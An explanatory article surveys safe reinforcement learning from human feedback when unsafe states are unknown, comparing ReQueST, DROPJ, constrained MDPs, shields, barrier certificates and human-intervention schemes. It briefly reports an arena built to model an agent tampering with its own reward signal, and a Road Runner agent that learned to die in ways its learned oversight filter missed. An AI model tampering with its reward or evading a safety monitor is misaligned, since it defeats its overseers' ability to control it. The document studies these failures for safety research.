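# Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback when unsafe states are unknown and queries are costly

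## The problem of an agent that does not know which states are unsafe

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries out actions, receives a score after each one, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Safe reinforcement learning deals with trials that can do harm. In learning from human feedback, the scores come from a person's judgement. The two overlap in problems where nobody can write down in advance what the agent should avoid.

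An agent learning to drive a car illustrates the difficulty. At every step, it sees an overhead image of the car and the surrounding road, then chooses how far to turn the wheel and how hard to press the gas and the brake. Nobody has told it that grass is bad. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns to avoid grass by repeatedly driving onto it and scoring poorly. This is harmless in a video game, but Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, point out that a real car learning this way would have to hit a post before it could learn to avoid posts. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, make the same point about a car and a cliff. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem.

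### States, rewards and human judgement

A *state* is the complete situation at one moment. For the car, it includes position, speed, wheel angle and which stretches of road it has already covered. An *action* is what the agent does next. The *transition dynamics* are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action, which for a car are the physics of engine, tyres and ground. A *reward* is a number assigned to each step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

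In symbols, the dynamics are a probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward is a function R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. This setup is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

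This definition represents danger only as low reward and does not mark any state as unsafe. An agent that maximises return will therefore pass briefly through dangerous states whenever the later rewards outweigh the loss.

An *observation* is the information the agent's sensors provide about the state. In papers on learning from images, "state" often means the camera image, which is fine as long as the image contains everything that matters. Rahtz and colleagues use separate notation for states and observations, and the difference is especially important for danger.

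Someone has to supply the reward function. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) observes that this is easy for a game like Go but hard for driving a car or controlling a robot arm, because the designer cannot foresee every behaviour the agent might produce. The alternative is to ask a person, who labels a single step as good, unsafe or neutral, picks the better of two short clips, or draws a curve showing how well the agent is doing throughout a clip. Researchers then train a neural network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and its predictions serve as R for the steps no person has judged. They model the reward instead of copying the person's actions because a description of what the person wants should carry over to new starting points, where the copied actions may no longer fit.

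A reward model removes the need to program the reward, but it does not by itself make learning safe. Leike and Reddy (2019) explain in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that in earlier methods, the person judged what the agent had actually done. The agent therefore had to enter an unsafe state before anyone could object to it.

### The conditions of the problem

Two methods define the setting, under conditions that each rule out a familiar solution. Reddy and colleagues, at Berkeley and DeepMind, developed ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). They assume that the agent starts without knowledge of the dynamics, the reward or the unsafe states. A person knows the reward and the unsafe states, but querying that person is costly. Kazantzidis and colleagues developed DROPJ ("Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and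 Justifications"). They keep all of these conditions and state others explicitly: the agent cannot sample experience for free, states and actions are continuous, and the input consists of images.

If the unsafe states are unknown, nobody can give the agent a list of them or a program that checks each move. Much of safe reinforcement learning starts with such a program, usually as a constraint that the agent must respect. The states are unknown only to the agent. A person can recognize an unsafe state on sight but has never turned that ability into a rule. Where the real danger is irreversible, Kazantzidis and colleagues count the states close to it as unsafe, so that people can still observe examples under controlled conditions.

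When the dynamics are unknown, the agent cannot learn by failing repeatedly in a simulator, which is the usual remedy, or plan with equations of motion. It can gather new experience only in the real environment, where each trial can do damage.

Without a reward, the agent could practise endlessly in a perfect simulator and never find out whether it was doing well. The missing reward also rules out standard offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from old recordings but needs a reward value for each recorded step. The two methods differ slightly in how much of the reward the agent must learn from the person. Reddy and colleagues fix the values of good, neutral and unsafe steps in advance, so the agent has to learn which steps belong in which class. In DROPJ, the agent must also learn the relative values from the person's comparisons between clips.

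When queries are costly, a person cannot judge everything the agent does. An episode of the driving game lasts up to 1,000 steps, and Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 episodes for their basic experiment, so labelling every step could require as many as 600,000 answers. Supervising the agent live is no less demanding. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the DROPJ work by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, notes that under live supervision the agent must pick the right moment to ask and then pause its task while it waits, which a moving vehicle can rarely do. Query counts are also hard to compare across methods, because a query in ReQueST asks for a label for one step, while a query in DROPJ asks for a comparison between two segments and a reason.

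Continuous states and actions make it impossible to check every case. A person could in principle mark the bad squares on a chessboard, but a steering angle can take any value between full left and full right, and no two frames of a drive are quite the same. The agent must therefore extend what it learns about one dangerous state to neighbouring states that no one has labelled.

A method can still draw on two resources. The first is a stock of reward-free recordings, which are past trajectories of images and actions without scores. The method can use them to learn a world model, a simulator that predicts the next images from past images and chosen actions. The recordings have to cover enough of the possible situations for this to work, so Kazantzidis and colleagues want them to include past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle that stops gently against foam barriers. The second resource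 is a person who understands the environment reasonably well, even if they can't state a rule for what is dangerous.

Rahtz and colleagues write that their only assumption is a human who can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. This is a fair contrast with other work on safe exploration, which often relies on a written constraint or a list of unsafe states. Taken literally, though, the claim omits the recordings their method needs, which someone must have produced by exploring the environment thoroughly and more or less safely. Leike and Reddy similarly overstate the difficulty of their setting when they call it "the hardest version" of safe exploration. They describe human feedback as the agent's one source of information, yet their method begins by training a world model on recorded data. An agent with neither recordings nor a simulator would face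 an even harder problem.

### Danger in pixels

Unsafe states are harder to recognise from images than from coordinates. In a task where the agent receives its coordinates, an unsafe region is a set of coordinates that a short formula can describe. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size DROPJ uses for basic Car Racing, is a list of 21,168 numbers, none of which stands for "grass" or "edge". The agent has to pick out the pattern that the person means by those words, and that pattern moves across the image as the car turns. Colour helps in the driving game, where the road is grey and the grass is green, but it helps less in the 3D arena of Rahtz and colleagues, who randomise the colours of the walls and floor.

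A single frame can also omit information needed to tell whether a state is unsafe, such as the car's speed. A car just before a bend can look the same whether it is crawling or about to slide off, but only in the second case is it in danger. According to the documentation for Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the public version of the driving game, a row of indicators at the bottom of the window includes the car's true speed. For their basic experiment, Kazantzidis and colleagues crop out the bottom 12 rows of pixels, so the agent must infer the speed from changes in the view. Reddy and colleagues treat the game as partially observable, meaning that one observation does not determine the state, and give the reward model a summary of earlier frames along with the current one.

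The reward can also depend on history. In Car Racing, a step is good when the car reaches a new patch of road and neutral when the car is on a patch it has already visited, but the two can look identical. In the 3D arena, eating an apple is visible only as the apple's disappearance from one frame to the next, so when Rahtz and colleagues had people label the moment of eating, they gave the reward model five frames at a time. The arena's camera also looks out from the agent's position, so an edge behind the agent does not appear in the picture.

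### Safety during training and safety during deployment

Training is everything that happens before the agent is put to use, and deployment is that use. An agent can be safe in one phase and unsafe in the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning may produce a careful driver after many crashes in training. An agent that learns entirely inside a world model is safe during training, because entering an unsafe state in a simulation is not a safety violation. Simulated crashes are even useful, since they give the person examples to judge. But the agent may be unsafe in deployment, where it depends on its world model and its reward model. Kazantzidis and colleagues stress that it will still enter unsafe states if the reward model has failed to capture what the person considers unsafe. A wrong prediction by the world model can have the same effect.

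Claims about safety during training depend on when researchers start counting violations. Kazantzidis and colleagues start after the recordings are made. Everything from then until deployment takes place in the world model, so their count of training violations is zero by construction, although they deliberately took some unsafe actions in the game while making the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues count from the first recording, so a slip by one of the people they hired to explore the arena counts as a training violation. Reddy and colleagues gathered their recordings with random actions, which can lead into unsafe states. They argue that this risk is worth taking because it is spread over many tasks, since one world model can serve any number of later tasks in the same environment. That argument is reasonable where a violation means minor damage, such as a dented bumper, but much weaker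 where a single violation is intolerable.

Measures for deployment also differ. Kazantzidis and colleagues report the share of an episode's steps that the car spends on grass or kerb, so a long excursion counts more than a short one. Rahtz and colleagues count events, such as falls from an edge.

### The test tasks

Researchers have tried these methods on a small family of simulated tasks. Each task has a programmed true reward, so researchers can score an agent that never had access to that reward.

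| Task | What the agent receives | Actions | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Its position (two numbers) | Velocity in two directions | A trap region |
| Car Racing | Top-down image, 64 × 64 pixels in ReQueST, 84 × 84 in DROPJ | Steering, gas, brake | Off the road |
| Obstacle Car Racing | Top-down image, 128 × 128 pixels | Steering, gas, brake | Off the road, on a pothole, in collision with another car |
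| Apple arena with cliff edges | First-person image, 96 × 72 pixels | Forward or backward, left or right turn | Falling off the edge |
| Apple arena with blocks | First-person image, 96 × 72 pixels | Forward or backward, left or right turn | Touching a red block |

The navigation task of Reddy and colleagues relaxes two of the conditions, since the agent receives coordinates instead of images and the researchers hand-coded the dynamics. The task is meant to isolate the problem of a danger that the agent has no occasion to encounter. The agent moves in a unit square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left corner, close to the goal, and has little reason to go as far as the trap. In the test it starts in the opposite corner, with the trap between it and the goal.

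Car Racing generates a new track for every episode. Gymnasium's documented reward for the game gives points for each new piece of road and subtracts a little for each frame. It has no penalty for driving on grass, but a car that leaves the playing field loses 100 points. Reddy and colleagues, and later Kazantzidis and colleagues, instead give 10 points for a new patch of road, minus 1 for a step off the road, and nothing for a step on road already covered. One new patch therefore offsets ten steps on the grass. Reddy and colleagues chose this ratio to keep the car from driving too timidly, and reversed it in the navigation task, with minus 10 for the trap and 1 for the goal. A car can therefore score high in Car Racing despite a fair amount of unsafe driving, so readers have to look at the score and the violations separately.

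In Obstacle Car Racing, their own extension, Kazantzidis and colleagues add potholes, which slow the car abruptly but do not disable it, and slow-moving cars that follow a fixed program. The agent now has to avoid several kinds of unsafe state, and avoiding one can lead it into another, since the easiest way around a pothole may be over the grass.

The apple arena of Rahtz and colleagues is a 3D space with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps. In the cliff version, the arena has no walls, and a fall ends the episode. Both versions come in three sizes. In the larger sizes, the edges or blocks are farther out but the apples in the open are in the same place, so the largest arena leaves the most room for error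 and is the easiest.

In the version with blocks the danger is less obvious, because touching a block breaks nothing. The distance between two red blocks in the arena encodes the reward, which is zero at about one metre and rises by one point for each further metre. An agent that learns from this signal changes its own reward when it bumps into a block. The environment corrects the distance on the next step if the agent moves one of the blocks, but if it moves the other, the reward stays wrong until the episode ends. Rahtz and colleagues built this version to represent a machine that has access to the mechanism people use to tell it how well it is doing.

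## What safe reinforcement learning usually assumes

Most researchers in safe reinforcement learning start with an existing definition of danger or a sensor that already measures it. They disagree about how strict the safety requirement should be.

### A limit on expected cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds a cost function c(s, a) to the ordinary problem. The cost might be 1 for a step into an unsafe state and 0 for every other step. A policy π then has an expected return J and an expected cumulative cost J_c:

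J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E is the average over everything random in the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent's problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer picks. If there are several kinds of danger, each has its own cost function and its own limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, which they revised in April 2026, still assume this form unless they state otherwise.

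A small problem with known dynamics has an exact solution by linear programming. For larger ones, researchers usually fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, maximising this Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so λ acts as a price on unsafe behaviour. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price:

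λ ← λ + α (J_c(π) − d)

where α is a small step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. The reward that Reddy and colleagues use for Car Racing, with its small penalty for leaving the road, is the same construction with the price fixed in advance and no limit at all. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a fixed weighting of this sort needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent will respect any particular limit.

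### Why an average is not a prohibition

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The long route earns 5 points and is always safe. The shortcut earns 10 but always takes the robot over a ledge, which has a cost of 1. The designer sets d, the limit on expected cost, at 0.1. Ignoring discounting, a robot that takes the shortcut with probability p earns 5 + 5p points on average and has an expected cost of p. The best policy that satisfies the constraint has p = 0.1. It earns 5.5 points on average and sends the robot over the ledge on one trip in ten.

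The multiplier gives the same answer. With a multiplier of λ, the short cut is worth 10 − λ, so the robot always takes it when λ is below 5 and never takes it when λ is above 5. When λ is exactly 5, the two routes are worth the same, and a random mixture of them gives the best permitted result. The optimal solution therefore includes some falls, and better training would not remove them.

Setting d to zero closes the gap in theory, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if the probability of incurring it is zero. But this applies to the finished policy and guarantees little about safety during learning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a well-known alternative that keeps each policy change small and limits how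 far an update can exceed the constraint, but this bound still applies to expected cost. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), therefore judged the method unsuitable for machines that must be safe in every state they visit.

A hard constraint is stronger because it requires c(s, a) to stay within the limit at every step with probability 1. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sort seven common formulations largely by this difference between limiting an average and requiring certainty. The joint chance constraint falls between the two and limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. This is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This substitute is cautious because the probability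 of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them.

Stricter formulations usually yield less reward, but they also tend to come with stronger safety guarantees during training. Most of the online algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for hard constraints guarantee safety while the agent is still learning, whereas DOPE is the only one they list for expected cumulative cost that does.

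Kushwaha and colleagues extend the classification to risk measures, such as the average cost in the worst few per cent of episodes, and to rules in formal logic. Each formulation contains a cost function, a set of unsafe states or a written rule, and they differ only in how they use it. None covers a danger that the agent must learn about through costly queries. Kushwaha and colleagues class specifying the right objective as a neighbouring field that complements their own.

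A CMDP agent need not know the unsafe states in advance, however, because it can discover them from the costs it receives. This resembles the setting of ReQueST, except that the environment provides the costs at every step, without queries, and only after the agent has acted. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, object that such an agent learns what is safe by comparing safe trajectories with unsafe ones, so it cannot avoid violations during training. Even on a simple simulated pendulum, the cost-based methods they tried needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories.

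### Knowledge that prevents the first mistake

To avoid even the first violation, an agent needs outside knowledge of what is dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) have a designer provide this knowledge as a logical rule, such as "the water level never falls below one litre" or "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". An algorithm combines the rule with a coarse model of the environment to form a game in which the environment moves, the agent responds, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. Solving the game in advance identifies every situation from which the agent can still avoid losing, whatever the environment does.

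The resulting shield is a strict safety filter. It either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. Because the calculation accounts for future states, a shielded car heading for a cliff brakes while it can still stop. The shield otherwise leaves the agent free to learn.

A shield needs the rule, the coarse model and a function that translates each state into the terms of the rule. For a camera-driven car, this function would have to judge from an image whether the car is on grass, which nobody has programmed it to do. The bibliography of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later shields for unknown dynamics and for partial observability, so shields have come to depend less on a model. It is harder to remove the need for a rule, since a shield works by enforcing one.

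Dalal and colleagues replace logic with measurements. Their method assumes that sensors report quantities such as temperature or distance from an obstacle, and that each has a known limit C. From logged data, a neural network learns how strongly an action a will change such a quantity in the next step:

next value ≈ current value + g(s) · a

A *safety layer* then makes the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps the predicted value within C. Suppose the current speed is 9, the limit C is 10, and g(s) is 2. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 1, the predicted speed is 9 + 2 × 1 = 11, so the layer reduces the acceleration to 0.5. This correction takes only a few arithmetic operations when at most one limit constrains the action at a time.

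In simulation, the layer kept violations at zero throughout reinforcement learning. That count excludes the earlier data collection, in which Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and ended an episode whenever it violated a constraint. The use of logs resembles ReQueST's use of recordings, but these logs contain safety measurements, which reward-free recordings lack. The layer also relies on actions having smooth, short-term effects. The potholes in Obstacle Car Racing fit that assumption badly because they slow the car abruptly.

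Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues rely even more on smoothness in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They assume that a small change in state or action changes the next state by at most a proportionate amount, so what the agent observes in one place limits what can happen nearby. They argue that safe learning is impossible in general without some assumption of this kind, because in a system with sudden jumps a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour.

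Their agent also starts with an approximate model of the dynamics, a policy that is safe in a small region, and a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must decrease at every step as the system settles towards its target. The agent expands the region in which it can show that this quantity decreases, and collects data only there. In simulation, it learned to control a pendulum this way without ever letting it fall.

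This method is hard to use on camera images because it checks the state space cell by cell, which is feasible for a pendulum but not for thousands of pixel values. It also equates safety with being able to return to the target. A car that can steer back from the grass to the road would count as safe, even if the person wants it never to touch the grass. A later method, *ActSafe* (2024), combines a guarantee under a similar regularity assumption with experiments on visual control, where it significantly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

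Luo and Ma require less knowledge of the dynamics. Their algorithm, CRABS, learns a *barrier certificate*, a function h that divides states into those it certifies and those it does not. It must satisfy three conditions:

- h is at least 0 in the starting state.
- h is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- If h is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 in every next state that the policy could lead to.

Together these conditions imply that the agent never enters an unsafe state, because it starts on the certified side and never leaves it. The third condition also excludes states that look harmless but from which no action can prevent a later failure, such as a fast car just short of a wall. (Reachability analysis, also from control theory, computes safe regions from a model of the dynamics.) CRABS learns its dynamics model as it trains, estimates the model's error, and requires the third condition to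 hold for every next state that the error estimate allows. To explore, it tests several proposed actions in the model and takes one that stays on the certified side. If none does, it uses a policy it has already certified.

CRABS had no violations on tasks where earlier methods had hundreds, but each state in these tasks consisted of only two to four numbers. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee, since neural networks estimate both the certificate and the model's error. Their setting is in one respect harder than that of ReQueST, because the agent has no recordings. But the user must specify the unsafe set, which the algorithm hard-codes into h, so CRABS cannot run when the unsafe states are unknown.

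CRABS and the Lyapunov method both need a safe starting policy. This is often the easiest requirement to meet. A parked car is already safe, although a hovering helicopter needs a skilled controller. Rahtz and colleagues relied on something similar when they asked people to explore the arena carefully. An agent given a safe policy knows some acceptable behaviour but not how far it can depart from it, so an agent that knows only that a parked car is safe has no safe way to learn to drive.

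### Pixels in, costs supplied

Most of these methods work on a handful of measured quantities. *Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm whose agent sees only camera images, is a test case for whether learning from images removes the need for a supplied definition of danger. The algorithm learns a world model that compresses the images into a latent state and predicts future images, rewards and costs. It then trains two policies inside that model, one to pursue reward and another to keep costs down while imitating the first as closely as it can.

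Before each action, the algorithm simulates several steps under the reward-seeking policy and adds up the predicted costs. If the sum exceeds a limit, the agent takes its action from the safer policy instead. This lets the agent anticipate a danger not yet visible in the current frame, which a penalty on the current step alone would not allow.

The costs and rewards both come from Safety Gymnasium, a public set of benchmark tasks. In the Circle tasks that Oseni and colleagues use, the agent moves around in a circle, and the environment assigns a cost of 1 to every step outside a boundary. The network that predicts costs learns from these values. The agent has to work out what the boundary looks like in pixels, but the benchmark's code already defines where it is and signals every crossing.

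Nightmare Dreamer trained on a million steps of interaction, each with a cost value from the benchmark program, so a person replacing that program would have to give up to a million answers. Oseni and colleagues allowed the methods they compared it with ten times as many steps. The agent also learns in the environment itself, so any boundary crossing during training is a safety violation.

The paper's result on control from images is encouraging but narrow. Oseni and colleagues report costs near zero for two simulated robots on the first and easiest of the three Circle tasks, and they leave comparison with other methods that use a world model to future work. One such method is SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which also combines a world model with Lagrangian methods and reaches nearly zero cost.

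Other recent work relaxes different assumptions but keeps the supplied signal. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) describes a driving agent that learns offline from overhead images, using a dataset that lists a reward and a cost for every step. The agent in *Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* learns how to weigh reward against safety without human labels, but it still receives both quantities. In principle, the cost predictor in any of these systems could learn from human answers instead, without changes to the planning that follows.

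### Substitutes that need no written definition

Some approaches other than ReQueST also avoid a programmed definition of danger. Rahtz and colleagues discuss imitation learning, offline reinforcement learning and constrained learning with a learned constraint. They argue that each is less suitable than their own method, but they did not run any of them. Their experiments compared two variants of ReQueST, a standard agent with access to the true reward, and an agent that moved at random.

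An imitation learner copies the actions in demonstrations. Rahtz and colleagues argue that the quality of those demonstrations limits its performance, while an agent that optimises a reward should be able to surpass the people who trained it. They say their recordings need not show anyone doing the task well, but concede that covering the whole environment takes more data than imitation does.

A ReQueST agent could in principle surpass people, but in the cliff arena it ate two of the three apples on average, and a competent demonstrator could well do better. For safety, matching a careful person might be good enough. The 160 person-hours spent on the recordings could also have produced many demonstrations, and only an experiment could show which use of the time gives the safer agent. A better argument for ReQueST is that careful demonstrations contain few unsafe states. If small errors lead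 the imitator towards an edge that no demonstrator approached, it has no example to copy and no estimate of how bad the edge is.

Offline reinforcement learning looks for the best policy that the recordings support, rather than just copying them. Wachi and colleagues consider it promising for safety, given enough data, because training involves no contact with the real environment. Rahtz and colleagues point out that the recordings here have no rewards, so a person would still have to judge some of them to train a reward model. They expect this to be less efficient than judging imagined trajectories, because the person can comment only on what is in the dataset.

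That is plausible where the recordings rarely show danger. In the navigation task of Reddy and colleagues, the comparison methods failed to learn about even one unsafe state, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But an imagined clip is only as accurate as the world model, whereas recorded clips show what really happened. In the arena, people also drew negative rewards for states close to an edge, and safe recordings can contain many such states. It is therefore unclear how much efficiency the imagined clips gain, and Rahtz and colleagues did not measure it.

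They also object that, without a simulator, the only way to find out whether an offline agent is safe may be to run it in the real environment and risk an accident. They say the same of an agent with a learned constraint, although they call the comparison with such an agent "invaluable".

This is a serious problem for anyone who has no simulator, but it isn't an argument against either substitute in particular, because the recordings that train ReQueST's world model could also train a model for testing an offline or constrained agent. In their conclusion, Rahtz and colleagues similarly suggest that a simulator learned from data could let people check an agent's behaviour before deployment. Researchers now use learned video simulators to evaluate policies, which is the subject of *StressDream* (2026).

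A learned simulator does not fully solve the problem for ReQueST either. If the world model wrongly predicts that a car will grip the road in a fast bend, the agent will plan to take the bend fast, and testing the agent in the same model will not reveal the error. A separate simulator trained on different recordings would be a better check. ReQueST could also include a learned constraint, with one network predicting reward and another predicting cost inside the same world model. The designer could then set an explicit limit on predicted cost, which a single reward score does not allow.

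The table below compares the external inputs each approach needs. "Reward" and "cost signal" mean values that the agent receives without asking a person.

| Method | Known unsafe set | Cost signal | Simulator or model | Reward | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP with a Lagrangian | No | Yes, at every step | No, but training violations are then real | Yes | No |
| Shielding | Yes, as a logical rule | No | Coarse model | Yes | No |
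| Safety layer | Yes, as limits on measurements | Yes, the measurements | No, but logged data | Yes | No |
| Lyapunov method | No, safety means stability | No | Approximate model | Yes | Yes |
| Barrier certificates (CRABS) | Yes | No | No, learned during exploration | Yes | Yes |
| Nightmare Dreamer | No | Yes, at every step | No, learned during exploration | Yes | No |
| Imitation learning | No | No | No | No | Yes, a careful demonstrator |
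| Offline safe reinforcement learning | No | Yes, in the recordings | No | Yes, in the recordings | No |
| ReQueST and DROPJ | No | No | No, learned from recordings | No, learned from a person's answers | No, though careful explorers make the recordings safer |

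## Asking a human while the agent acts in the real environment

Most methods for safe reinforcement learning assume a cost signal. A person can replace it by watching the agent and stopping dangerous actions in time, but this requires their attention.

### Blocking actions before they happen

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on Atari video games. They call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner may drive too slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian. Their scheme, human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), works as follows:

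1. The agent proposes an action, and the person looks at it before it takes effect.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward.
3. The computer stores the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions.
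5. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, the person leaves and the Blocker takes over permanently.

The Blocker is a learned safety filter. Saunders and colleagues set it to block even when it was fairly unsure, because letting a catastrophe through is worse than stopping a harmless action. The agent also received the game's score as an oracle reward, which is a true reward that a program supplies at every step without querying a human, so the person had to teach the agent only about danger.

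William Saunders and Girish Sastry watched the agent themselves for about four and a half hours per game, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Nothing in Atari is catastrophic, so they chose outcomes to forbid. In Pong, the paddle must not come near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not die on the first level. An overseer can avert each of these with a last-moment correction. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need real skill at the game to catch it. A car entering a bend too fast is closer to this harder case.

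In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, because their networks gradually forgot a danger the agents no longer encountered. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A filter that blocks such actions therefore has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid them.

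The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. The agent can replay part of the first level by dying at the right moment, and it scores more there than on the second level. The reward therefore favours dying, so the agent learns to look for ways to die that the Blocker does not recognise. After 16 million frames it found one, which was to run to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

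Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is a fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight but still one death every 10,000 frames. Even people who had designed the experiment and knew exactly what to look for had mislabeled some frames.

### The labour of watching

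The time a person must spend watching follows from a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person takes to judge one frame, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 20,000 frames to judge and about 4.4 hours of work.

The total was this low only because a new agent makes mistakes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock, or about 330 eight-hour working days. Supervision therefore takes more human time as the agent becomes more careful. It also takes more time when dangers are rare or hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where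 the agent can walk off ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. A person would need at least a year to watch them all.

They concluded that their implementation would not scale, and suggested several remedies. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, or learn a model of the world and use it to work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. ReQueST does both inside its world model. Another remedy is to call the person only when needed, but the rule for when to call must then catch every new danger.

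### Asking in unfamiliar surroundings

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) gives the agent a rule for when to ask a human. The agent moves on a grid and examines the four neighbouring cells before each step. If it has already asked f questions in the same surroundings, it asks another with probability p^f, where p is a setting between 0 and 1, so it always asks the first time. After three questions, the chance of another is 12.5% if p is 0.5 and 97% if p is 0.99.

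A question offers two possible moves, and the person picks one, accepts either or rejects both. The agent also records short clips of its behaviour and sometimes asks the person to compare two of them later. Frye and Feige avoid a reward model, because an agent that optimised one in the real environment would have to try dangerous actions. They train the policy π directly to predict the answers:

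probability that the person prefers a₁ to a₂ = π(a₁ | s) / (π(a₁ | s) + π(a₂ | s))

*How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) keeps the rule for when to ask but gets more information from each answer, to reduce "bother cost", the burden of repeated questions. In JPAL, the person also gives a justification, which warns the agent if at least one of the two moves is fatal. In the full method, JPAL-HA, the agent responds to a warning by asking about other moves it could make from the same position.

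Both teams tested their methods on a small island, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. The table gives averages per training run, up to the point where the agent found the best route. Each question compares two moves. The teams used different islands and settings, so only rows from the same team are comparable.

| Tested by | Method | Deaths | Questions before a move | Questions afterwards |
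|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frye and Feige | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Frye and Feige | Later comparisons only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Frye and Feige | Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Frye and Feige | Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Parenting, p = 0.95 | 0.07 | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | JPAL, p = 0.95 | 0.04 | 31.1 | 1.6 |
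| Kazantzidis and colleagues | JPAL-HA, p = 0.95 | 0.02 | 25.9 | 1.5 |

When the agent asks matters more than how many questions it asks. With about 50 questions, there were 47 deaths when the questions came after the moves and fewer than one when they came before. When Kazantzidis and colleagues relaxed the settings of JPAL-HA, including lowering p to 0.8, the agent asked only about two fewer questions before moving but died six times as often.

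These totals are small because the island is small. JPAL-HA learned the route in 38 steps and asked about 26 questions, roughly two for every three steps. Kazantzidis and colleagues also had eight people train a real wheeled robot, which took five minutes on average. They report an answering time of 5.9 seconds per question, but that was the fastest session on a computer, and the average session works out at about 8.3 seconds. Even at the faster rate, an agent that asked as often as JPAL-HA would need more than an hour of answers for one 1,000-step episode of Car Racing.

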